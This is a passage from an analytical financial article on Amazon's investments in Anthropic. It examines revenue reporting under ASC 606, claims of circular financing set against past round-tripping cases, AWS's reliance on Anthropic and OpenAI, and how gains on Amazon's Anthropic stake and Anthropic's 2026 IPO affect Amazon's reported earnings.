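Anthropic reports the hospital's full $100 as revenue and the $16 fee as a sales and marketing expense, which accountants call gross reporting. Under net reporting, Anthropic would record $84 of revenue and no fee expense, and its profit would be the same.

Accounting rules require a company to report gross revenue if it is the principal in the sale, meaning that it controls the service before the customer receives it. A company that arranges a sale for someone else is an agent and reports only its fee. Anthropic considers itself the principal because it sets the price and is responsible for providing the service. OpenAI disagrees, and has told investors and employees that gross reporting inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars.

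In 2025 the difference was only the $351 million in fees, or about 8% of Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI's figure is more plausible for 2026. If the marketplaces still charge 16 cents per dollar, net reporting would have reduced Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months by about $2.3 billion, to $30.9 billion. That matters when comparing Anthropic's sales with OpenAI's, but much less when asking who pays for the computing, because $30.9 billion is still far more than $18.8 billion.

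#### Amazon's own use of Claude

Amazon's purchases of Claude for its own use or products are different because that money comes from Amazon. If Amazon pays for its engineers to write code with Claude, Anthropic may pay some of that money back to AWS for computing.

Amazon's purchases of Anthropic's software aren't artificial if its engineers need the software. Amazon bears the cost in its own accounts, just as it would if it bought from a company that didn't use AWS. But these purchases aren't evidence that Anthropic has enough outside customers to pay its AWS bills.

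Amazon's own use of Claude was probably a small part of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides at least 10% of its revenue, and 龙 reports that the draft prospectus mentioned two unnamed customers at 12% each. They may well have been the coding company Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot, which Zitron named as Anthropic's two largest customers that year. If so, Amazon bought less than about $460 million of Claude for itself in 2025. Its use could have grown a lot since then, and it could have spent more than $3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 while staying below the 10% threshold.

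### Amazon's direct and indirect help

Baker argues that Amazon helped Anthropic directly, by giving it cash, and indirectly, because an investment from such a large, established company gave other investors more confidence to invest. On this view, a substantial part of what Anthropic spends on computing from Amazon and Google comes from those two companies, directly or indirectly.

#### Why nobody can trace the cash

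The direct part of the argument is true. Baker even understates it by counting $5 billion of Amazon purchases in 2026, when Amazon made two purchases of that size. But it is hard to say what the cash paid for.

Money is fungible, meaning that dollars are interchangeable. Suppose Amazon invests $1 million in Anthropic on the same day that customers pay Anthropic $1 million. The next day, Anthropic pays AWS $1 million and puts the other $1 million into government bonds. A critic could say that Amazon's investment paid the AWS bill, but Anthropic could say with equal accuracy that its customers paid the bill and Amazon's investment bought the bonds.

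Forbidding Anthropic to spend Amazon's investment at AWS would have made little difference, because Anthropic could have used the investment for salaries and paid AWS with the customer money that would otherwise have covered those salaries.

If Amazon had invested nothing, Anthropic would probably have bought much less from AWS in 2024. Zitron lists about $2.1 billion that Anthropic raised from other investors that year, and Google had promised another $2 billion in late 2023, part of it spread over time. Together, these fall well short of the $5.6 billion in cash that Anthropic reportedly used in 2024. Anthropic also had some money left from earlier rounds and might have persuaded someone else to invest more.

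Amazon's investment also affected where Anthropic bought computing, because the early deals made AWS its main cloud provider. Without those deals, Anthropic might have used Google's cloud more, so AWS could have lost business even if Anthropic had raised all the money it needed elsewhere.

By 2026 Anthropic could easily have afforded AWS without Amazon's investment. Even without the $18 billion Amazon has invested in total, it would have had $113.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September.

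The discount on the April shares also suggests that Anthropic wanted more than cash from Amazon. It could have raised the same $5 billion from investors who were reportedly offering more than twice Amazon's price, and given up fewer than half as many shares. But computing capacity was much harder to get than cash, and by the summer Anthropic was paying a premium for capacity at short notice. Anthropic probably accepted Amazon's low price because Amazon could supply chips and power.

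This makes it unlikely that Amazon's cash increased the total amount of computing Anthropic buys, though it may have helped Amazon win business from other clouds. A shareholder might reasonably ask whether Amazon would have sold as much capacity at the same price without investing. But that question is about how Amazon competes with Google, and Anthropic's demand would be real in either case.

#### Whether Amazon persuaded other investors

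Baker's argument about confidence is harder to test. It's most convincing for 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic had very little revenue and outsiders had few ways to judge it. Amazon, as a supplier, could see how much computing Anthropic was using, and it had engineers who could assess the models, so its decision to invest gave other investors some evidence about Anthropic's prospects. But they had reason to discount that evidence, because Amazon wanted Anthropic's cloud business and might have bought shares it wouldn't have wanted purely as an investment.

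In 2026 investors had much more evidence to judge Anthropic by. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February, two months before Amazon's new deal. Of the $65 billion it raised in May, $50 billion came from investors other than the large cloud companies, and its revenue more than doubled that quarter. Amazon's $5 billion can hardly have convinced them to invest. Its promise of up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity may have mattered more, since Anthropic couldn't keep growing without enough capacity to run Claude.

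Even where Amazon influenced other investors, those investors were risking their own money. If a pension fund buys shares because Amazon did, and Anthropic then fails, the fund bears the loss. Baker's phrase "directly or indirectly" puts these investors' money in the same category as Amazon's, but their money shouldn't count toward the part of the AWS bill that Amazon funds. Otherwise, almost any money Anthropic raised after 2023 could count as Amazon's.

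But if Amazon sold its shares or declined to invest again, other investors might conclude that it knew something they didn't and lose confidence in Anthropic. In 2024 that could have left Anthropic unable to pay for its computing. It would have much more time to respond now. Sean calculates that at the end of September, before the IPO, Anthropic's cash, short-term investments and unused credit equaled 2.1 times everything due under its commitments in the following twelve months.

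## When Anthropic's payments count as AWS revenue

Amazon can report Anthropic's payments as AWS revenue once it has supplied the computing they pay for, even though it owns part of Anthropic. But it also has to consider the price it paid for its Anthropic shares, because overpaying a customer for shares in effect gives that customer a discount on computing. In April 2026 Amazon seems to have bought Anthropic shares for less than they were worth, so Anthropic may have paid for some of its computing in stock.

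### Selling to a customer you partly own

The US rules on revenue are in Topic 606 of the accounting code (ASC 606). According to a brief by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, the core principle is that a company records revenue as it transfers goods or services, in the amount it expects to receive for them.

Part ownership changes this only if it gives the seller control. If Amazon controlled Anthropic, it would have to combine the two companies' accounts, and AWS's sales to Anthropic would no longer count toward Amazon's revenue because they would be transactions within one group. Amazon is far from controlling Anthropic. It has no seat on Anthropic's board, and its shares are nonvoting. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) puts its stake at just under 15%.

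Amazon also needs a valid contract. Centri's *ASC 606, Revenue from Contracts with Customers* lists the conditions, which include that the contract has commercial substance and that the company will probably collect the money. A contract has commercial substance if it changes the risk, timing or amount of the company's future cash flows. Two firms that pay each other $10 million for services neither wants would fail this test, because their payments cancel out. The AWS contract passes easily, because Amazon has to build and run data centers for a decade and receives at least $110 billion for doing so.

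The collection test covers the customer's ability and intention to pay, but not where the customer got the money. Deloitte's *Determine the Transaction Price* explains that a customer's credit risk helps decide whether a contract exists. In 2024 Anthropic relied on investors, including Amazon, to pay its AWS bills, but it could still have passed the test because it had the cash. A separate rule on payments to customers protects against a seller funding its own sales.

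AWS must then deliver a distinct service. The customer must be able to benefit from it alone or with other things it can readily get, and the service must be separable from the seller's other promises. Computing meets this test because AWS rents it to thousands of companies Amazon has no stake in, and Anthropic buys it from suppliers that own no Anthropic shares. Part of the arrangement could be a lease if Anthropic controls particular machines, and Deloitte's *Scope* notes that leases fall under different rules. Amazon would still earn that income while Anthropic had the machines, not on the day it signed the contract.

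In *Circular Sales*, the accounting writer Steven Bragg tried to apply tests like these to Amazon and Anthropic using only their public announcements. He found a genuine business reason for the purchases but called the deal a gray zone because outsiders couldn't see the contracts. He wanted to know whether Anthropic had a minimum commitment and whether Amazon's later investments depended on how much Anthropic spent.

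Anthropic has since answered both questions in its S-1. There is a minimum, and the remaining investment depends on Amazon delivering capacity, not on Anthropic's spending. Bragg also asked whether AWS charges Anthropic market prices, which is still unknown because Anthropic didn't publish the cloud contract.

### Why the shares and the computing belong together

A company must combine sales contracts that it makes with the same customer at about the same time if it negotiated them as a package with a single commercial purpose, or if the payment under one depends on the other. Buying shares is not a sale, so ASC 606 doesn't cover it, and Amazon might prefer to account for its investment separately from AWS's revenue. But Deloitte's *Consideration Payable to a Customer* advises companies accounting for a sale to include any payments to the customer that are "economically linked" to it, even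 if they extend beyond the sales contract.

The April share purchase was very likely connected to the cloud contract, since Amazon announced the $5 billion investment and the $100 billion commitment in the same statement. The $15 billion still available is tied even more closely to AWS, because Anthropic can draw it only after Amazon has delivered capacity.

Amazon's purchase in May is easier to separate from its computing sales to Anthropic. It bought $5 billion of stock in a funding round alongside investors who had no computing to sell. If it paid the same price as they did, the purchase included no hidden discount on computing.

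AWS still has revenue when the investment is linked to the cloud contract, but Amazon has to work out how much of the money was really for shares and how much was for computing.

### If Amazon pays too much

Under ASC 606, a seller that gives money to a customer must subtract it from the revenue it reports on its sales to that customer, unless the money pays for something distinct that the customer supplies in return. Even then, any amount above the fair value of what the seller receives reduces its revenue.

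In an example from Deloitte, a company sells goods for $10,000 and pays the same customer $1,000 for a service worth $600. The extra $400 is a discount, so the company reports $9,600 of revenue. If it can't reasonably estimate what the service is worth, it has to deduct the full $1,000 and report $9,000.

The same comparison with fair value shows whether the seller has overpaid for shares, even though shares aren't a service. It also helps to ask whether the seller could have got the same benefit from someone who doesn't buy its products, or would have wanted it without the sale. Anthropic's shares pass this test, since sovereign wealth funds and other investors with no cloud business were eager to own them.

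Suppose Amazon pays $5 billion for shares worth $4 billion. The extra $1 billion is a discount on computing, which Amazon deducts from revenue gradually as it makes the related sales. If those sales total $110 billion over ten years, the discount is about 0.9%. AWS then reports $991 million in revenue for each $1 billion it bills Anthropic, or $109 billion over the ten years.

Even if the shares were worthless and AWS had to deduct the whole $5 billion, it would still report $105 billion in revenue, although Amazon would also have lost $5 billion on the investment.

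Nothing suggests that Amazon overpaid in April, when Bloomberg reported that other investors had offered more than twice its price.

Overpayment is more plausible for the $15 billion that Amazon has yet to invest. Because Amazon's ownership is capped at 12%, it would probably receive interest-free notes for any money it invested today. If Anthropic had to repay $5 billion after five years and the market interest rate was 5%, the notes would be worth about $3.9 billion when Amazon handed over the cash, giving Anthropic a benefit of about $1.1 billion. But the right to convert the notes into shares could easily be worth more than that, and Amazon would have to count it before deciding whether AWS had given a discount.

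### If Amazon pays too little

Suppose Amazon pays $5 billion for Anthropic shares worth $8 billion. Anthropic has given up $3 billion of value, and Amazon has to decide what Anthropic received in return.

If the $3 billion was payment for computing, Amazon records it as an advance from a customer and moves it into AWS revenue gradually as it delivers the service. AWS would eventually report $113 billion in revenue from a customer that had paid $110 billion in cash. If Amazon negotiated a good price as an investor, AWS records no extra revenue, and Amazon can count the $3 billion in its profits only as a gain on its shares.

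The US accounting standards board addressed payment in shares in a 2025 update, ASU 2025-07. A company that receives a customer's shares as payment applies ASC 606 first, according to Crowe's *Accounting for Share-Based Payment From Customers*. Crowe warns companies to check whether the shares were payment for goods or services or came from a financing or investment arrangement. Amazon's April purchase is difficult to classify because it has features of both.

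In April, Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic stock at the $380 billion valuation from February's round. Investors were reportedly offering $800 billion by then, a valuation at which Amazon's stock was worth about $10.5 billion. The May round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, or $900 billion before the new money, which made the stock worth between $11 billion and $12 billion. Amazon's apparent discount was therefore at least $5.5 billion, more than it paid for the shares.

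There are good reasons not to count the whole discount as payment for computing. The relevant value is the one when the companies made their agreement, so the May price is only indirect evidence. An offer reported in the press is weaker evidence of value than a completed sale. Amazon also received nonvoting shares in a private company, which it could not easily resell, and the companies may have agreed on the price some weeks before announcing it.

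Even the companies involved find such securities hard to value. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, found that Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same convertible notes differed by $15.7 billion. That was roughly a tenth of what the shares behind Amazon's notes were worth at the IPO price, about $153 billion. A gap that size wouldn't explain why Anthropic sold stock at less than half of what others would pay.

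Anthropic probably accepted a low price for its shares partly to get scarce computing. If so, there is a reasonable case for treating some of the discount as AWS revenue. Amazon could answer that it was already an investor, that its money and chips had helped Anthropic grow, and that start-ups often give strategic investors a good price.

| What Amazon's $5 billion of shares was worth | AWS revenue if Anthropic pays the $110 billion minimum | Average effect per year |
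| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $105 billion | $500 million less |
| $4 billion | $109 billion | $100 million less |
| $5 billion | $110 billion | None |
| $8 billion | $110 billion to $113 billion | Up to $300 million more |
| $10.5 billion, based on the reported April offers | $110 billion to $115.5 billion | Up to $550 million more |

Outsiders can't tell which treatment Amazon chose. Amazon's filings state the amount it paid and the type of stock it received, and Anthropic's state the minimum commitment and the ownership cap. Coverage of the filings doesn't mention Amazon dividing the April price between shares and computing, or adjusting AWS revenue. Investors still get more information about this relationship than about most of Anthropic's others. Cape Fear Advisors counted eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, and found that both sides named only four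 of them, including Amazon's, in their 2026 filings.

The choice hardly matters for AWS as a whole, because even the largest adjustment in the table is about 0.3% of AWS's current annual sales. It matters more to anyone estimating what Anthropic really pays for computing, because a $5.5 billion discount on its stock would add 5% to the cost of the contract.

### What made the round-tripping cases fraudulent

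The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has pursued several companies for recording their own money as sales. Bragg gives the example of Qwest, a telecom company that swapped fiber-optic network capacity with its rival Global Crossing in 2001. Both companies recorded revenue from the swap. Bragg reports that the SEC made Qwest reverse $63 million of revenue from that swap and $950 million from all its swaps.

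Swapping network capacity can be sensible, since a company with spare lines in Denver may need some in London. But if a company doesn't need the capacity it receives, the two sales cancel each other out. The SEC alleged that Qwest bought capacity it had no use for so that it could book a sale in return, and that it secretly promised some buyers that they could exchange what they had bought.

Homestore, which ran property-listing websites, used a longer chain. It paid suppliers inflated prices for products and services. The suppliers used the money to buy advertising from a media company, and that company bought advertising from Homestore. Homestore then reported its own cash as advertising revenue. This was improper because Homestore paid prices it would not otherwise have accepted, on the understanding that the money would come back, and its executives hid the connection from the auditors.

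A case against AOL is closer to Amazon's position. In 2005, the SEC alleged that AOL had given other companies the money to buy online advertising they would not otherwise have bought. AOL's parent, Time Warner, paid a $300 million penalty.

A critic could fairly describe Amazon in 2024 the same way, since Anthropic would probably have bought much less from AWS that year without Amazon's investment. But Anthropic couldn't afford the computing it wanted. According to the SEC, AOL's customers didn't want the advertising, though they could have bought it. Anthropic used the computing to train and run Claude, and Amazon received securities that turned out to be worth many times what it paid for them.

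Amazon and Anthropic buy from each other, as Qwest and Global Crossing did. Amazon buys access to Claude, and Anthropic buys computing. These are different services, and each company has an obvious use for what it buys. To show round-tripping, a critic would need evidence that Anthropic was paying for chips it left idle, that Amazon was buying access to Claude that its staff didn't use, or that a secret agreement released Anthropic from its minimum. No such evidence has come out, but public documents can't rule out a secret agreement because the cloud contract is unpublished.

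### How much AWS depends on Anthropic now

Amazon reported AWS sales of $46.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up 39.3% from a year earlier, which it called the fastest growth in nearly five years. At that pace, annual sales would be $184 billion. Anthropic's minimum commitment averages $11 billion a year, or about 6% of that.

Anthropic's actual share of AWS revenue could be higher or lower. According to leaked bills, Anthropic paid AWS $519 million in September 2025. Three months at that rate would equal 3.4% of AWS's latest quarterly sales, but Anthropic has grown too much since then for its bill to have stayed that low. The upper limit is 10.7%, which assumes that AWS received all $4.9 billion that Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026 on computing outside its short-term contracts.

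A customer whose spending grows faster than AWS's sales accounts for a larger share of AWS's growth than of its total sales. AWS's quarterly sales rose by about $13.0 billion in a year. Anthropic's AWS bill in the third quarter of 2025 was about $1.2 billion, if the leaked figures are right. The table compares two possible bills for the third quarter of 2026.

| Anthropic's AWS bill, third quarter of 2026 | Share of AWS sales | Share of AWS's growth over the year | AWS's growth without Anthropic |
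| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2.75 billion (average under the minimum) | 6% | About 12% | About 36% |
| $4.9 billion (upper limit) | 10.7% | About 28% | About 29% |

Anthropic may therefore account for a substantial part of AWS's acceleration, but AWS would be growing quickly without it. Amazon reported that AWS grew 28% in the first quarter of 2026, before the new contract began. S&P Global (2026) put second-quarter growth at 36.8%, with sales of $42.2 billion.

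Financial analysts have tended to underestimate Anthropic's spending. Morgan Stanley forecast that AWS would earn $1.28 billion from Anthropic in 2025, nearly $3 billion in 2026 and $5.6 billion in 2027, according to AllMind AI's *Amazon's alliance with Anthropic is paying off handsomely*. The leaked bills show that Anthropic paid $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. By September it was paying at a yearly rate of $6.2 billion, more than the forecast for 2027.

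Barclays came closer with a September 2025 estimate, reported by Longport, that Anthropic was adding about one percentage point to AWS's growth and could soon add four. Based on the two bills in the table, Anthropic would have added about 5 to 11 points in the third quarter of 2026.

In spring 2026, Bank of America analysts expected AWS's first-quarter sales to rise by about $900 million from the previous quarter. AllMind AI's *Anthropic growth set to boost Amazon's AWS revenue acceleration* reports their view that Anthropic alone could add as much as $1 billion. According to Finviz's *Anthropic's AI Boom Could Mean Big Money For Amazon's AWS*, the analysts reached that figure by assuming that AWS would win about half of the $12 billion Anthropic was expected to spend on training models that year.

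AWS's sales rose by about $2 billion, to $37.6 billion. A large contribution from Anthropic or strong demand from other customers could explain the increase, but Amazon doesn't publish how much of AWS's revenue comes from Anthropic.

Amazon is unlikely to have to publish it soon. The 10% threshold for disclosing a large customer applies to the whole company's revenue, not to AWS's alone. Amazon's total sales were $201.9 billion in the third quarter, so Anthropic would have to spend about $20 billion in a quarter to reach the threshold, more than four times the upper limit in the table.

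These figures also exclude what AWS earns from selling Claude to its customers through Bedrock. *Amazon's Bedrock Mix and Anthropic Deal Terms* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the improvement in AWS's operating margin in early 2026 to those sales. If Claude became less popular, AWS would lose Bedrock revenue as well as payments from Anthropic.

### Contracts that are not yet revenue

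Backlog is contracted revenue that a company hasn't yet earned. AWS's was roughly $578 billion at the end of September 2026, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's $110 billion equals about 19% of it. The true share was probably a little lower, because the contract began in May and the computing Anthropic had used since then was no longer in the backlog. At the average rate, Anthropic would have used about $4.6 billion in those five months, which would lower its share to 18%.

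Suppose AWS supplies $900 million of computing in March and Anthropic pays for it in April. Before March, the $900 million is part of the backlog. In March, Amazon moves it from the backlog to revenue, and Anthropic owes Amazon the money. Amazon receives the cash in April, long after paying for the chips and the building. A cloud company with a growing backlog can therefore spend cash for years before the backlog brings any in.

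The backlog can also shrink without AWS supplying any computing, if Anthropic buys less than its minimum and has to make a true-up payment. AWS could report that payment as revenue. Under ASC 606, a seller that expects a customer to leave part of its purchase unused can record the unused part gradually, as the customer uses the rest. Otherwise, the seller waits until the chance that the customer will use the remaining part is remote. The payment would be real cash but a poor sign of demand, so an investor would want Amazon to report it separately.

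#### Anthropic and OpenAI together

OpenAI accounts for much of the remaining backlog. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) puts AWS's contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic at $248 billion. Subtracting Anthropic's $110 billion leaves about $138 billion for OpenAI, or 24% of AWS's backlog. Together the two labs would make up about 43%.

That percentage is approximate because AIStockWire counts contracts at face value and includes some amounts that are only upper limits. Amazon's backlog should contain only firm commitments, and both labs have already used some of what they ordered. But even if the true figure were a third, that would be a remarkable concentration for a business with so many customers.

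Amazon has also agreed to fund both companies. The Next Web pointed out that the April deal with Anthropic came two months after Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. So about two-fifths of AWS's contracted sales depend on two customers that Amazon both funds and supplies. Circular financing is a minor concern for Anthropic's current payments to AWS, since they are a small part of AWS's sales and Anthropic can cover them from its own revenue. The concern is more serious for the backlog, which depends on what both labs can afford over many years.

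Anthropic's filings state when it can leave its AWS contract, but OpenAI has made no public filing, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts. OpenAI's purchases will also come later than Anthropic's. Amazon expects OpenAI's use of Trainium chips, which should reach about two gigawatts, to start growing only in 2027.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, forecasts that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. AWS's sales are currently running at $184 billion a year, so one year of 40% growth would add about $74 billion. Anthropic's minimum commitment of $11 billion a year can supply only a small part of that, and some of the $11 billion is already in AWS's sales. To meet the forecast, AWS needs OpenAI to make its purchases on schedule, Anthropic to buy far more than it has promised, or its other customers to increase their spending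 very quickly.

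## How Anthropic's rising valuation enters Amazon's profits

When investors pay more for Anthropic's shares, Amazon reports a higher profit, even if it has sold none of its stake and received no cash. These gains added about $67 billion to Amazon's pre-tax income in the first nine months of 2026. After tax, they made up about 45% of its net income, close to Baker's estimate of roughly half. Without the gains, Amazon's price-to-earnings ratio would rise from 21 to about 34, which is lower than Baker's figure of nearly 40.

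Amazon did not set the prices that produced these gains. The May 2026 round led to the biggest gain, and investors other than the large cloud companies supplied most of the money in it. Public buyers have since paid much more per share.

### How Amazon values its notes and shares

According to Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, the company revalues its Anthropic convertible notes every quarter at fair value, an estimate of the price they would fetch in an orderly sale at the time of valuation. Nobody trades the notes, so Amazon bases the estimate on evidence such as what investors paid for Anthropic's other securities, when Anthropic might go public, and what its next share offering might look like. It then applies a discount because the notes are hard to sell.

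Amazon records changes in the notes' value in other comprehensive income, which covers gains and losses that affect a company's net worth but don't count toward its profit. By the end of March 2026, Amazon had accumulated a $36.3 billion gain on the notes that had not appeared in net income.

Amazon carries its Anthropic preferred stock at the same value from quarter to quarter until somebody pays a different price for similar Anthropic stock, or until Amazon concludes that the stock has lost value. The whole change then goes into net income as part of non-operating income. It doesn't affect operating income, which measures how Amazon's stores and cloud business are doing.

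When Amazon's Anthropic notes convert into preferred stock, the gain on them moves from other comprehensive income into net income. In the first quarter of 2026, notes that had cost Amazon about $0.4 billion became preferred stock that it recorded at about $4.9 billion. The conversion added the $4.5 billion difference to net income but did not change Amazon's net worth, which already included it.

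Amazon factors in expected funding rounds when it values the notes but not when it values the preferred stock, so the notes tend to rise in value first. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon wrote up its preferred stock by $12.3 billion after Anthropic's February funding round, while its remaining notes gained only about 3%. Amazon had probably already allowed for most of that round when it valued the notes in December.

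The same pattern continued on a larger scale in the third quarter, when Amazon's notes rose from $97.9 billion to $146.2 billion as Anthropic's stock market listing approached. Its preferred stock, which would turn into common shares at the same listing, rose by $39 million. At the price per share Amazon used for the notes, the preferred stock would have been worth about $38 billion more.

### The gains quarter by quarter

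The table covers the quarters from 2025 onward in which Amazon's reports identify gains on Anthropic. All the gains are before tax.

| Quarter | Gain in net income | What produced it | Amazon's operating income | Amazon's net income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.3 billion | Conversion of notes | $18.4 billion | $17.1 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $9.5 billion | Higher value of preferred stock | $17.4 billion | $21.2 billion |
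| First quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion | $12.3 billion from preferred stock, $4.5 billion from conversion | $23.9 billion | $30.3 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About $50.5 billion | Higher value of preferred stock | $27.5 billion | $62.6 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $39 million | Higher value of preferred stock | $28.1 billion | $20.7 billion |

Amazon (2025) didn't say which securities produced the $9.5 billion gain. They must have been preferred stock, because gains on the convertible notes enter net income only when the notes convert, and none converted that quarter.

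The $50.5 billion is the second-quarter increase in the value of the preferred stock on Amazon's balance sheet, excluding new purchases. The stock was worth $32.0 billion at the end of March, and Amazon bought another $10 billion during the quarter. INDmoney reports that the total was $92.5 billion by the end of June. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income for the quarter and attributed most of it to Anthropic.

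Nearly all of that gain comes from one new share price. In May, investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion before adding their own money, about 2.4 times the $380 billion valuation in February. At that ratio, the $32.0 billion of existing stock and the $5 billion bought in April would be worth about $88 billion. The $5 billion bought in May brings the total to about $93 billion, very close to what Amazon reported.

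These gains make it harder to see how Amazon's business is doing, and can make it look worse. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's operating income rose by more than 60% from a year earlier, but its net income fell, mainly because the year-earlier figure had included $9.5 billion from Anthropic.

The gains brought in no cash. To calculate its operating cash flow for the first quarter, Amazon started with $30.3 billion of net income and subtracted $15.6 billion of non-operating income. It must record the tax expense on the gains now, but it will normally owe the tax only when it sells the shares.

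Amazon discloses the gains, and analysts know to exclude them. Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) warned in *Amazon postQ* that the second quarter's unusually large earnings included the $53.4 billion gain. Anyone who looks only at headline earnings per share could still be badly misled.

### Amazon's earnings without the gains

The price-to-earnings ratio is a company's stock market value divided by its yearly profit. Readers can check Baker's figures against Amazon's reports.

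Amazon's net income for the year to September 2026 was about $135 billion. At 21 times earnings, the company was worth about $2.83 trillion. Its gains on Anthropic that year were about $67 billion before tax, almost all in the first half of 2026.

The $67 billion of pre-tax gains added about $51 billion to Amazon's net income, because they also raised its tax expense. In its second-quarter report, Amazon attributes $15.9 billion of tax expense mainly to the higher value of its Anthropic stake. Without the gains and that expense, Amazon would have earned about $83 billion. Subtracting the full $67 billion leaves $67 billion of profit and a ratio of 42, close to Baker's figure, but this subtracts a pre-tax gain from an after-tax profit.

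| How to measure Amazon's earnings | Yearly profit | Price-to-earnings ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As reported | $135 billion | 21 |
| Without the gains, ignoring tax | $67 billion | 42 |
| Without the gains or the tax on them | $83 billion | 34 |
| Without the gains, the tax or the Anthropic stake itself | $83 billion | 31 |

The third quarter offers a simple check, since it included almost nothing from Anthropic. Amazon earned $20.7 billion, which is $83 billion a year.

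Whether 34 is the fairest ratio is debatable. It leaves out the profit from Amazon's Anthropic stake but uses a share price that includes the stake's value, which is inconsistent. Amazon valued the stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September. Subtracting that amount from Amazon's market value lowers the ratio to 31.

Baker's main point still holds. Amazon's shares cost at least 31 times what its own businesses earn, much more than the 21 times shown on stock pages.

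Fortune (2026) made a similar mistake about tax in April, when it wrote that Anthropic had supplied more than half of Amazon's pre-tax income for the first quarter. The $16.8 billion gain was 42% of Amazon's $39.8 billion pre-tax income. It was more than half of net income, which is measured after tax.

### Two values for the same notes

On 30 September 2026 Amazon valued its convertible notes from Anthropic at $146.2 billion, while Anthropic valued the same notes at $130.5 billion. Cape Fear Advisors, which found this $15.7 billion difference, calculated that Amazon's valuation was equivalent to about $79.44 for each share the notes could convert into, compared with $70.91 for Anthropic's.

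Both figures are estimates made before the shares had a market price, and small differences in judgment have a large effect on a holding this size. If both companies had expected an IPO price of $83, Amazon's figure would imply a discount of about 4% for the risk and the wait, and Anthropic's about 15%. Either discount could be reasonable seven weeks before a listing.

Cape Fear Advisors' partial explanation is that a company valuing its own debt has to account for the risk that it won't pay. That risk should matter little here because the notes had only $6.2 billion of principal, and almost all of their value came from the right to receive shares.

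Self-interest may not explain the gap, although Amazon benefits from a high value and Anthropic from a low one, because Anthropic's figure seems to have been higher than Amazon's three months earlier. Anthropic recorded a charge of $72.4 billion on its notes for the first half of the year and $94.3 billion for the first nine months, so about $21.9 billion of it fell in the third quarter. If no notes were issued or converted that quarter, Anthropic's figure at the end of June was about $108.6 billion, almost $11 billion more than Amazon's. Amazon may have waited longer to factor the IPO into its valuation.

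The disagreement doesn't affect Amazon's net income, because Amazon records changes in the notes' value in other comprehensive income. Net income therefore excludes Amazon's least certain gains from Anthropic.

### Why Anthropic reports a loss

Suppose a start-up borrows $100 and promises the lender ten shares, worth $10 each, instead of repaying the money. If the shares rise to $50, the start-up owes the lender shares worth $500. It has to report a $400 loss, although it has paid nothing and its business has done well. The other shareholders bear the real cost, because they will own a smaller part of a more valuable company.

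Anthropic's notes had this effect on a far larger scale. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year corporate losses on record. The $72.4 billion charge on the notes accounted for most of the loss, while Anthropic's operating loss was only $693 million.

A company doesn't normally record a loss when its own stock becomes more valuable, so Amazon's $12.3 billion gain on preferred stock should have no matching charge at Anthropic. Anthropic attributed its charge to the notes. An earlier Cape Fear Advisors article on Anthropic's accounts applied the rule "The investor's gain is the issuer's charge" to Amazon's gain, but the rule is true of the notes, not the preferred stock.

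The gains that raised Amazon's profit and the increases that caused Anthropic's loss came mostly from different securities. Amazon's $50.5 billion gain in the second quarter has no matching loss at Anthropic. The increase in the convertible notes' value caused a large loss at Anthropic but added to Amazon's net income only through the small portion that converted.

### From $380 billion to the stock market

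Fortune reported that Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026. A funding round in February 2026 valued the company at $380 billion. Anthropic then listed on Nasdaq in November.

Share prices are a better guide to the later increases than total valuations, because commentators count Anthropic's shares differently. The IPO price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion based on the 13.2 billion shares outstanding, or $1.5 trillion based on all 18.1 billion that it may eventually have to issue. The table uses the larger number from the IPO onward. All prices are adjusted for the ten-for-one split in September.

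| Date | Event | Price per share | Value of Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2026 | Series H funding round | $58.90 | $965 billion |
| 18 November 2026 | IPO price | $83 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November 2026 | First day's close | Just over $97 | $1.8 trillion |
| Late November 2026 | Low point | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion |
| 3 December 2026 | Latest reported close | $119.68 | $2.2 trillion |

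The offering consisted of 1.127 billion shares, worth $93.5 billion at the IPO price (Anthropic, 2026). It was the biggest IPO ever, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). The first trade was at $111.50. The shares lost much of that gain during the day but closed 17% above the IPO price, while US stock indexes hit seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

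The following week, the shares fell below what IPO buyers had paid. They recovered to $106.45 on 30 November (AiSeek, *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing*, 2026). Three days later they closed at $119.68 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise*, 2026), roughly twice the May price.

### How the IPO changes Amazon's accounts

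At the IPO, Amazon's preferred stock converted into about 1.64 billion Class N common shares, and some of its notes converted into another 293 million. Class N shares don't trade on Nasdaq, but Amazon can generally sell them as Class A shares, which do. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the two classes have the same rights except on voting and conversion.

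Amazon will therefore probably value its Anthropic shares at the market price every quarter and include the change in net income, as it already does with its other listed stocks. It will be able to record gains without waiting for a funding round, and will have to record a loss in any quarter when the price falls.

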